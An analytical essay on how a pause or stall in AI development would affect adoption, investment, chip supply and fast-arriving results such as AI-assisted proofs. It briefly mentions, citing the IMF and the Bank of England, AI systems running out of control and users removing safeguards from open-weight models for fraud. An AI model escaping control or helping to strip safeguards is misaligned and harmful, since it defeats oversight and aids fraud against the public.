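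Coding agents had spread in the meantime. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites a dataset showing a sharp rise in the number of code changes that agents such as Codex and Claude Code submit to shared projects. According to METR, Claude Code alone was writing about 4 per cent of the changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, by February 2026. Adoption did not require physical changes such as rebuilding a factory, and much of the delay in programming ended within about a year of the tools becoming good enough.

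But "the tools" covers new models, new software around them and the programmers' own practice, and all three changed between METR's trials. A rough calculation shows why it matters how much each contributed. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand. With AI it took about 119 minutes in the first trial and, for the returning programmers, about 82 in the second. If half of that proportional improvement came from better models, the same people using early-2025 models with the newer software and more practice would have needed about 99 minutes. That is almost the same as working by hand, so they would have had little reason to change how they worked.

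*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which followed open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, suggests that practice alone did little to increase the tool's benefits. The projects added 28.6 per cent more lines of code on average, but the only significant gain came in the first two months. The code also stayed more complex and set off more warnings from automated checks. If people mainly needed time to learn the tool, the gain should have grown. However, lines of code are a crude measure of output, and some users may have lost interest. A better test would compare the newest agent software running on an early-2025 model with the same software running on a current one.

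Older models were already good enough for less experienced workers. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collects earlier studies of tools that complete code or answer questions, not of agents. With these tools, customer-support staff became 14 to 15 per cent more productive on average, and the novices among them 34 per cent. In field experiments, programmers' output rose by 26 per cent, with larger gains for those newer to the job. If development had halted in 2023, existing tools could still have spread to many more such workers. But there would probably be no agents that experts would refuse to do without when working on familiar code.

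### The drop-in worker

Some people think that better models would make deployment much faster, as well as widening the range of useful tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Firms have to reorganise around today's AI because it can do only parts of a job, so somebody must divide up the work, supply the missing information and put the pieces back together. A new remote employee needs none of this, and can start with a laptop and an account, read old messages and ask colleagues when something is unclear. If a model could join a company in the same way, as a "drop-in remote worker", the company would hardly need to change. Aschenbrenner thought that such a system might arrive before firms had finished integrating earlier, weaker models.

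Consider again the insurer that needs 24 months to bring AI into its claims department. Suppose that a model released a year from now would need only six months of preparation. The insurer could wait for it, start then and finish in month 18. A halt would leave the insurer with its original 24-month project and so delay the change by six months, even though the existing model was good enough for the job. In general, a better model arrives in practice first if

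w + L′ < L

where w is the wait until its release, L′ is the time it takes to integrate and L is the time that the existing model takes. The longer the deployment lag is today, the more easily a future model can beat it. People usually cite long lags as a reason to expect little delay from a halt, but here a long lag makes delay more likely.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra fears that AI companies are heading straight for a very general system that learns new tasks from few examples and is as robust as a person. They might train it almost entirely on their own internal work and in simulated settings. The outside world would then see modest effects for some years, followed by very large ones. If Cotra is right, we can learn almost nothing from today's adoption figures about the benefits or harms that a halt would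 postpone.

Narayanan doubts that AI can learn a job before it is deployed. A system that books travel or buys things has to cope with unusual cases, and it will often have to learn how by doing real tasks in real organisations. That takes time, and customers may be unwilling to let it practise on them. Mistakes also do much more harm when an agent spends money than when it writes a report. Narayanan accepts that if skills learned in games and simulations transferred to open-ended work, that would count against this view.

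Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, raises another objection in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He argues that real workplaces are full of messy detail that coding and reasoning tests leave out, and that AI will become slower and more expensive as it takes on longer and more varied tasks. He expects that AI will need at least as much computing power to do all remote work as the brains of the people who do it now. His median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years, with roughly a 30 per cent chance of its happening within ten. He wrote in April 2025, before METR's estimates of the pace of AI progress rose, and a forecast made today might well be shorter. Even a perfect drop-in worker could not be deployed everywhere at once, because chips would still be in short supply.

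Drop-in workers would also face obstacles that have little to do with ability, such as liability and official approval. An employer can check a new clerk's references and fire the clerk for poor work, and a court can hold the clerk responsible for theft. These safeguards are harder to apply to software.

These objections weaken the claim that research will abolish the deployment lag, but they don't support the premise that deployment needs no further research. Narayanan's own position on reliability counts against that premise. When Cotra asked whether a small team could already build a dependable shopping agent if the agent could be slow and expensive, Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that extra computing could solve the reliability problem "without new innovations". Believing that institutions change slowly is consistent with believing that the agents they are waiting for do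 not yet exist.

The argument applies equally to job losses. A manager who has to redesign a department before cutting its staff may put it off for years. A drop-in AI worker would make the redesign unnecessary, so a halt that prevented such systems would preserve some jobs as well as delay the extra output.

### Older models and falling prices

If deployment didn't need better models, we might expect customers to ignore new ones. Maya Mikhailov told PYMNTS that most business customers do ignore them, but she offered no usage data. In Ramp's figures, most spending goes to the most capable model families, though a few very heavy users dominate the total.

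A firm that uses older or cheaper models can also still depend on new research. This year's cheap model can often do what last year's best one did, so if research halted, a firm that always buys the cheap model would stop getting better ones a year or so later.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. According to the 2025 Stanford AI Index, using a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. That is a fall of more than 280-fold in under two years, whereas the cost of steam power took about a century and a half to fall eightfold.

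Whether costs could keep falling during a halt depends on the rules. Some of the savings come from better chips and more efficient software, but a large part comes from training new, smaller models that match older, bigger ones. A ban on models more capable than today's would still permit such training, but a stricter pause might not.

Lower running costs can make an unchanged model worth adopting, but only if checking its work is affordable. On the median Remote Labor Index project, a client can afford to spend about $83 on trying the best current agent. If an attempt costs $50 to run and $40 of a person's time to check, the total is $90 and the client loses money. If running costs fall tenfold, the total drops to $45 and the same agent becomes worth using. With the best agent of mid-2026, however, the limit was about $32, so the $40 check alone would have lost the client money even if the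 model had been free to run.

If a halt still allowed inference to get cheaper, adoption would therefore spread mainly to work where the models are already nearly good enough, or where their output is quick to check. Fraudsters who don't check the output would get almost the full benefit of lower prices.

### Waiting for the next model

Better models can also delay adoption. In a 1976 essay, later reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), Rosenberg argued that a firm can sensibly hold off on a profitable new machine if it expects a much better one soon, even though refusing it may look irrational. Hall describes the choice as one between adopting now and adopting later. Much of the cost of adopting can't be recovered, so a mistake in timing is expensive.

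Later economists built the idea into their models. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, expecting cheaper or better tractors raises the true cost of owning one today, because a used tractor will lose its value sooner. *Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of this literature, describes a model in which each technology needs its own skills, so switching means learning new ones. David's conclusion for governments, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, was that a promise of faster innovation can slow adoption.

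Ethan Mollick applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2024 essay, *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. The name comes from a puzzle about interstellar travel, in which a ship that leaves early may arrive after a faster ship that leaves later. Likewise, a company that spends a year building software around a model's weaknesses may be overtaken by one that starts later with a model that doesn't have them.

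Suppose a firm plans over three years and must spend 100 on integration for each model it adopts. Today's model would earn it 60 a year, and next year's would earn 120. The firm has these choices:

| Choice | Net gain if progress continues | Net gain if progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep the model | 80 | 80 |
| Adopt now and switch next year | 100 | not possible |
| Wait a year, then adopt | 140 | 20 |

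If progress continues, the firm does best to wait a year before adopting AI, which then earns it 120 a year. If progress stops, it adopts at once, but AI earns it only 60 a year. Before integration costs, the halt therefore leaves the firm 60 ahead after one year, level after two, and 60 behind after three, after which the gap keeps growing. If the earnings come from cutting staff, the halt brings the first job losses forward but reduces the eventual number.

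A slowdown can have a similar effect without stopping progress. If next year's model would earn the firm 90 instead of 120, waiting and adopting now would both net 80, and if the improvement were any smaller, the firm would do better to adopt now.

A temporary halt can have effects that outlast it. Suppose the better model arrives one year late, at the start of the third year. The firm will already have adopted the old one, and switching would cost another 100 but earn only an extra 60 before the three-year plan ends. The firm therefore still earns 60 in the third year, although a model that would earn 120 is on sale. With a longer plan it would switch, since the extra earnings would repay the cost in 20 months.

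The effect depends on the cost of switching. If most of the integration work carried over and the second model cost only 20 to install, adopting now and switching later would net the firm 180, so it would not wait. A halt would then not make the firm adopt any earlier, and would cost it 100 over three years. A programmer whose editor offers a new model in a menu is in roughly this situation, while a hospital that has to repeat its safety checks for each model is closer to the original example.

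The pause in adoption that rapid progress can cause also tends to end as models improve. In the example, waiting beats adopting now and switching later only because the firm would earn less from today's model in a year than it would spend integrating it. It would earn more from next year's model than it would spend on integration, so it would gain nothing by waiting another year for a better one.

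Some evidence suggests that firms do behave this way, but it is mostly not about AI. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested a model of firms that expect the best available technology to improve, and found support for Rosenberg's argument. For AI, the evidence is largely anecdotal. More and more of Ramp's customers paid for AI during 2026 even though models were improving rapidly, so fear of buying too early can't have put most of them off.

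But a subscription is easy to cancel, and the theory predicts that firms will wait mainly when they must spend money they can't recover on one particular system. Firms have invested much less in this way, which fits the theory but fits several other explanations equally well, including busy managers and unreliable models. Records of postponed projects would be more useful than adoption figures. If firms tend to shelve large projects shortly before an expected release and revive them afterwards, they are probably waiting for better models, and a halt in AI development would push some of them to start.

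## What a stall would do to investment and computing power

A hospital can spend two years fitting a model into its records system and still depend on another company's data centre to run it. The fourth premise, that a slowdown would not itself disrupt deployment, therefore assumes that AI companies would keep their data centres running at prices the hospital could afford. The companies are building those data centres because they expect AI to soon earn far more than it does now. If investors stopped believing that, they could withdraw their money.

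The objection to the premise runs as follows:

1. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.
2. If it stops improving, investors expect less revenue.
3. Share prices fall and borrowing becomes harder.
4. AI suppliers cancel projects, raise prices or go bankrupt.
5. Customers adopt AI more slowly, or give it up.

Each step is plausible, but a crash could ruin many investors without ever reaching the hospital.

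### How much money depends on growth

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. A year ago they could pay for their data centres out of their profits, but now all except Microsoft invest more than their operations bring in.

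They borrow much of the difference. The Bank of England warned on 26 November that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt this year, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and thought that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. It put these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, at more than $4 trillion, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. In September the Bank had estimated AI-linked borrowing worldwide at about $450 billion, roughly double the 2025 level, according to Dünya's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*.

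Anthropic is an example of what the Bank means by circular. Amazon and Google invest in the company, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. If Anthropic's sales fell short of their expectations, both would lose as shareholders and as suppliers.

Revenue has grown quickly too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. In late 2025, Mint cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that the investment planned to 2030 would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue. Spending plans have grown since then. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics told CBS News, in *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic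 growth*, that sustaining the current level of spending would take $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s, which he thought very unlikely.

Revenue would have to grow by about 80 per cent a year to get from $105 billion to $2 trillion in five years. This overstates the growth needed, because other companies also sell AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have lately grown much faster than 80 per cent a year, but few companies keep up such growth once they are large.

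It is less clear that this growth depends on better models. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), the Bank of England said in July that investors' bets would pay off only with widespread profitable adoption, successful construction and easy access to finance. Better models might help with adoption, but so would better use of existing ones. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, told the Economic Times that frontier progress could slow by 20 to 30 per cent without changing the industry's economics, because the limit on sales is a shortage of computing power, Inc. Russia reports. Murphy has a strong reason to calm investors, since Menlo's stake in Anthropic is worth about $14 billion, and the slowdown he describes is far milder than a halt.

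Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing supports the objection, but it is better evidence about what a company would risk by slowing down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That risk depends on rivals continuing to improve, and a general halt would stop them too.

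### Why investment can fall while use grows

Share prices depend on expected growth, so they can drop sharply while a company's sales are still rising. A standard formula for the value of a share is

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the yearly return they require and g is the rate at which they expect payouts to grow for ever. With r at 10 per cent and g at 6 per cent, the share is worth 25 times the payout. If a stall lowers g to 4 per cent, the share is worth less than 17 times the payout, a fall of a third.

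Chip orders are even more sensitive to a slowdown. Suppose customers need 100 units of computing power this year and 200 next year. The industry then has to buy another 100 units. If demand grows by only 50 per cent, it has to buy 50, so chip orders halve even though customers use 50 per cent more AI than before. Chipmakers would see this as a collapse, but the hospital would not notice any change.

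So a fall in AI investment would show that the people building data centres had lowered their forecasts for growth in AI use, not that people were using AI less.

AI investment may fall even without a stall. Capital Economics expects it to grow more slowly in 2027 and to shrink in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Revenue could also disappoint while models keep improving. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.6 billion, but grew by about 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. If investors would have lost confidence in 2028 anyway, a halt in 2027 would only bring the crash forward by a year.

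### What a crash would cost the economy

Several official bodies have modelled a fall in AI shares. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled a moderate fall in October 2025, which its *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) summarises. A year later it modelled a sharper one, in which share prices plunge and companies cut AI investment because productivity or profits disappoint. The news reports *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026), 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) and Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) each give a different figure for the damage, perhaps because some describe the total loss of output and others a single year's growth, or because they took their numbers from different scenarios. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* reports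 the Bank's July estimate for Britain.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the American economist Jason Furman (2026) ran a similar exercise on the Federal Reserve's main economic model. He estimates that the data-centre boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because American companies import roughly three-quarters of what they buy for it. The boom has also raised share prices, which makes households feel richer and spend more, bringing the total to about 0.6 per cent. The model is roughly symmetrical, so if the boom ended and the share gains vanished, the economy would lose about as much as it had gained, but more quickly.

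| Estimate | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | World growth down 0.4% |
| *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* | Sharp fall in AI investment and asset prices | World GDP down 1.1% by 2028, US output down 1.8% |
| 凤凰网 | AI boom turns into a crash | Up to 1.3 points off world growth in 2028 |
| Geo News | Decline in AI investment | World GDP down 0.4% by 2028 |
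| Bank of England, in LBC | Fall in AI shares spreads to Britain | UK GDP down by up to 2.2 points |
| Furman | Data-centre boom ends, AI share gains disappear | US growth down about 0.5 points in the first year, 0.25 in the next |
| Capital Economics, in EconoTimes | Pullback in AI investment | US growth down about 0.3 points |

These losses would be painful, but Furman expects nothing like a recession, and an IMF official told Reuters that even the sharper fall was unlikely to cause a global recession. The timing could make the damage worse, because the IMF believes AI investment has been offsetting the economic drag from the war in the Middle East (The Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026).

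Most of the lost output in these estimates comes from data centres that nobody builds and from households that spend less because their shares are worth less. None of the estimates measures AI use, and households can cut other spending without giving up AI. A stall would hurt adoption more indirectly, because firms that are short of money tend to cut training, consultants and new software, which make up much of deployment.

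### Railways and fibre-optic cable

People who expect a crash to do little harm to adoption are usually thinking of railways and the internet, where investors lost heavily but the equipment remained for the public to use.

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction continued because investors had bought the shares in instalments. They paid a deposit and owed the rest whenever the company called for it, so companies could keep collecting money for years after the price had collapsed. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices. The network grew from roughly 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850, and passenger journeys more than doubled in the five years after the peak. But companies never built about a third of the mileage Parliament had authorised.

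AI companies have signed contracts that would work in much the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* totals the deals named in the filing at about $800 billion. Anthropic can't walk away from its biggest commitments to Broadcom, Google and Amazon unless the supplier fails to deliver or otherwise seriously breaches the contract. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Brown also expects long construction times to keep current data-centre projects going, provided demand for AI holds up. Computing power would therefore probably keep growing for a year or two after a crash in AI shares.

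American telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, partly because the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. When the boom ended, Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, and most of the new fibre lay unused. New owners could buy networks for a small fraction of what they cost to build, so the price of carrying data fell steeply. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005, and the share with broadband at home rose from about 3 per cent to about 30.

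The fibre crash helped users because it left cable owners with so much idle capacity after 2000, but AI has very little to spare. Token demand appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*), and Anthropic told investors that its customers want more computing than it can provide. If AI companies stopped building now, customers would compete for chips that are already in use, unless the companies moved chips out of research.

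Technology kept improving through both crashes. Engineers went on making better locomotives after 1845, and computers, modems and websites all became much better between 2000 and 2005. These cases suggest that use of a technology can survive a loss of funding, but they can't show what happens when funding falls because the technology has stopped improving.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The collapse of the AI market in the late 1980s comes closer to that. Companies had been buying expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a specialist's task, such as working out which parts a customer's computer order required. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred.

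The market for Lisp machines began to collapse around 1987, because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same programs without special hardware and for much less money. Customers were also finding that expert systems were hard to extend and costly to maintain. A system that configured computers, for example, needed new rules whenever the manufacturer changed its products. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics, the leading maker, followed in 1993.

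In *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995), the business researcher Grandon Gill followed up expert systems that companies had built by 1987. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse. Most of these failures happened because developers had left, users had never accepted the system, or management had moved on to other things, rather than because of poor technical or economic performance.

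This is the best historical evidence against the fourth premise. Companies dropped these programs even though they were still available and many still did what their buyers had wanted. They did so because software needs people to maintain it, and those people had better prospects elsewhere once the field went out of fashion. A claims department running on a frozen model in 2029 would have a similar problem if the engineers who connected the model to the company's records had all left.

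But the comparison is loose. Expert systems earned far less than today's AI, and each needed its own specialists, whereas one team can maintain a general model for millions of customers. Many people also choose to use a general model themselves, while managers often chose expert systems for their staff. Some of the techniques also survived under other names in ordinary business software that applies rules to loans or orders, so Gill's figures may overstate how much of the work disappeared.

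### Perez's theory of crashes

The economist Carlota Perez treats a crash as a normal stage in the spread of a technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanised cotton mills to computing. Each begins with an installation period, in which investors hoping for quick gains pay for more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. This period ends in a crash, followed by a turning point in which governments change the rules and industry takes over the lead from finance. The technology then spreads through the whole economy during a deployment period, and its benefits reach more people.

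If AI fits the pattern, a financial crash might be the start of wide deployment. But the turning point can take a long time. In Perez's account, the crash of 1929 interrupted the age of cars and mass production, whose deployment period came only after the Second World War. A 15-year wait for benefits after a crash is too long to support the claim that a slowdown would cause little delay.

Critics have questioned whether there is a pattern. In 1984, Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued that anyone who explains long waves of growth by technology has to show what causes the waves, why they occur when they do, how one group of inventions affects an entire economy, and why the process repeats. They concluded that existing theories didn't adequately explain any of the four. Perez's later version gives a fuller account of causes, but it still rests on five cases. Dating each revolution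 also involves judgement, so a historian who already knows how a technology spread can usually find a crash that came before it.

The theory is also hard to apply to AI, because Perez regards AI as a development within the computing revolution that began in 1971, whose great crash came in 2000. On that reading, the theory doesn't cover the effects of a crash in AI shares. Engineers were also still improving the technology during Perez's deployment periods, as they were in the railway and internet cases.

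### How long chips last

Railway track and buried cable can last for decades, so new owners had plenty of time to find customers. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. If nobody replaced the chips after a crash, the equipment left behind would lose most of its value between 2027 and 2033.

But the chips are unusually young. The world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all the chips companies had bought, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Even if owners had retired none of their older chips, 78 per cent of the capacity in mid-2026 was less than a year old. If every chip lasted exactly five years and nobody bought more after mid-2026, at least 78 per cent of that capacity would still work in mid-2030, and all of it would be gone a year later. Real chips would fail more gradually, but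 most of the loss in capacity would still come several years after a crash, when investors might have returned.

Chips also become outdated, which is a different problem. In Epoch AI's index, one Nvidia GB300 chip can do as much of this work as eight of the older H200s, and the next generation should more than double that again, as *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains. The index measures potential performance, and in a test with a real model the GB300 delivered about half of what the index implied. An owner should keep an old chip running as long as

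pq > e

where p is the price of a unit of AI work, q is the number of units the chip does in an hour, and e is the hourly cost of its electricity and upkeep. What the owner originally paid for the chip doesn't matter. Newer chips make the H200 obsolete by pushing p down. If a crash stopped people from buying newer chips, p would fall more slowly, and the H200 would stay worth running for longer.

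The formula also shows why AI can never become as cheap as spare fibre. Sending more data down a cable that is already in use costs almost nothing, but a model uses electricity and chip time for every answer. When demand is weak, competition can push the price of AI down towards e/q, but not below it. This minimum is trivial for drafting an email, but it might not be for an agent that works on a project all night.

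### Whether users pay the full cost

If customers were paying less than it costs to serve them, AI companies that lost funding would have to raise prices or shut down. Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, told CBS News that AI companies would have to raise prices to cover their costs if investors stopped covering the shortfall.

Anthropic's paying customers already bring in several times what it spends to serve them. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic received $16.3 billion from these customers and spent $2.4 billion serving them, which left 85 cents of each dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing took another 19 cents. In the second quarter, revenue also covered research, and Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion. Serving free users cost up to $640 million over the six months. OpenAI has not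 published comparable accounts, so its position is less certain.

Anthropic's revenue, which ran at $67 billion a year in the third quarter, does not yet cover the cost of the computing power it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Even if Anthropic gave up research completely and used all this computing to serve customers, partner fees and marketing would still take 19 per cent of revenue. It would then need revenue of about $127 billion a year to pay for the deals, before salaries and other costs.

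Anthropic needs to nearly double its sales, which would take two more quarters at the third quarter's growth rate of 45 per cent. It also has time, since Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion on hand and the payments will rise gradually. The outcome of a halt would depend on whether existing models could bring in the extra revenue. That seems possible because few firms use AI heavily today, but nobody has measured it.

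If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would be left with the chips and a strong reason to find someone to use them. Its creditors would own models that still brought in far more than they cost to run. Somebody would very likely buy the business and keep it going, much as new owners did with the fibre networks. A hospital using one of the models might face a worrying few months and a new contract, but it would probably not lose the model.

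Prices might even fall, because a company that has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not will accept any customer who pays more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. Competition would also push prices down. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, points out in Mint that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones. If the leaders stopped improving and their rivals did not, customers would soon have several equally good models to choose from, and Anthropic could no longer keep 85 cents of every dollar.

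Criminals' access to AI is even more secure. According to World Journal, the Bank of England notes that open-weight models may cost less to run than proprietary ones, and that users can more easily remove their safeguards. A fraudster who has downloaded such a model can keep using it even if its maker fails. A stall might also bring job losses sooner. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that, since the 1980s, American employers had shed routine jobs mostly during recessions. If a crash in AI shares caused a downturn, firms might use existing AI to cut staff they would otherwise have kept for a few more years.

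### Moving chips from research to users

A halt in training would free chips to run existing models for customers. How much this would help depends on how AI companies divide their computing power between training and serving customers, which they rarely disclose.

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's filing. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 per cent of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on paying customers and about 7 per cent on free users. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Paying customers' share was as high as 44 per cent a year earlier, so research's share grew while total spending also rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending was similarly divided in 2024, with about $5 billion out of $7 billion going on research.

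If Anthropic moved all of its research computing to customers and free users, those users would have almost three times as much computing as now. This gain could happen only once, and at last year's pace, the world's inference capacity grows by the same factor in eight or nine months. So if a crash stopped all chip purchases on the day of a halt, users would for most of a year have more computing than they would have had without the halt, and less after that. If growth would have slowed to threefold a year anyway, the advantage would last about a year. Chips would keep arriving under contracts that AI companies can't cancel, which would extend the advantage.

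A full transfer is unlikely. Some of the 66 per cent is used to run Claude to write Anthropic's own software, which the company would still want under a halt, and some goes to safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more moderate shift to slow AI down. Companies would log what they use their chips for and publish the totals. In an illustration, the share going to research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while customers get 51 per cent. That is nearly twice the share Anthropic's paying customers get now, an increase equal to about five months of growth at last year's pace.

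Conversely, a shortage of computing could slow research. Rajan thinks that if American politicians blocked new data centres, investors would force AI companies to use less of their computing to develop models and more to earn money. He also expects the shortage to raise the cost of using AI, which would make employers slower to replace staff. A limit on construction could therefore slow both research and adoption, while a limit on training would slow research but make adoption cheaper for a time.

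Less demand for new data centres would also make computer parts cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the building boom has raised the price of memory chips and other components. Lower prices would help a hospital that wanted to run an open-weight model on its own computers.

Engineers would be harder to move than chips. Rajan mentions that Anthropic has set up a joint venture, Ode, which places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry to help them use AI. A halt would free more people for this work, which many organisations find hardest. But someone who is good at training models may be less good at persuading a claims department to change its habits, and may not want that kind of job.

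### An agreement or a surprise

Investors would probably react less badly to an agreed slowdown than to an unexpected technical stall, because a temporary agreement postpones profits that a stall might eliminate. If investors require a return of 10 per cent a year, delaying profits by two years reduces their value by about 17 per cent. A stall that lowers expected long-run growth from 6 to 4 per cent reduces their value by a third, as in the earlier example. A moderate agreement, such as Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, would cost investors much less than either.

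An agreement would also save AI companies money. Research spending is the main reason Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of the year, and it can't cut that spending alone without falling behind. If all its rivals cut theirs too, each company could keep its customers and spend less. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that it will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does the same. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

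A technical stall would free up less money and computing power at first. No company would know whether its rivals were also stuck, or whether one more expensive training run would solve the problem, so they might all keep spending on research while their share prices fell. Much of the computing power that could have served customers would stay in research. The news would also be worse, because customers and investors would learn at the same time that the next model would not fix the current one's faults. Some firms that had been waiting for a better model would then adopt the current one, but others might conclude that AI had been a fad, as many managers did with expert systems.

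Agreements to pause also carry financial risks. Investors might doubt that a pause would end on time, or that every company and country would respect it. A sudden legal halt with no end date could frighten them as much as a technical stall.

A slowdown might also prevent a crash. According to 凤凰网, the IMF listed AI systems running out of control, or being used in a devastating cyberattack, among the events that could destroy investors' confidence. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in October that without safeguards "the risks may exceed the opportunities". If a slower pace made such an event less likely, the baseline would be riskier for investors than it looks, and an agreement could protect the funding that deployment depends on.

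## Effects that arrive quickly and effects that arrive slowly

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Independent experts certified it the next day. A new drug, by contrast, typically needs about ten years of trials and official review after chemists find it. No single deployment lag describes both, so the effect of a slowdown depends on what is delaying each use of AI. It may be the lack of a better model, but it may also be an organisation, a physical process or a law.

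### Proofs that count at once

Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude to produce 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that he had proved the right statement, and separate programs then checked the proof.

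Unreleased models also produced the autumn's other famous results. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) showed that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. In October, the company published 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). In December, it released six papers presenting a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, along with a Lean proof of the central claim, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*.

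Once a model was good enough to find these proofs, almost nothing else delayed them. A halt that delayed such models by two years would have delayed the proofs by about as long, unless somebody else had found them first. Somebody may have done so for the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to other mathematicians months earlier. If it is correct, the world would have had a proof anyway once Masullo finished writing it and others finished checking it.

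The effect of a halt also depends on when it starts. In September, OpenAI said that an internal model had settled more than 100 long-standing math problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A halt last summer might have prevented that model. If the halt began today, the model would still exist, and mathematicians could use it if the rules allowed OpenAI to release it.

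Hardly anyone would have expected a halt in AI development to delay a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Forecasters with strong track records had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another of them by the end of the year at 10 per cent. Estimates of how much a halt would set back mathematics in 2027 could be just as wrong, in either direction.

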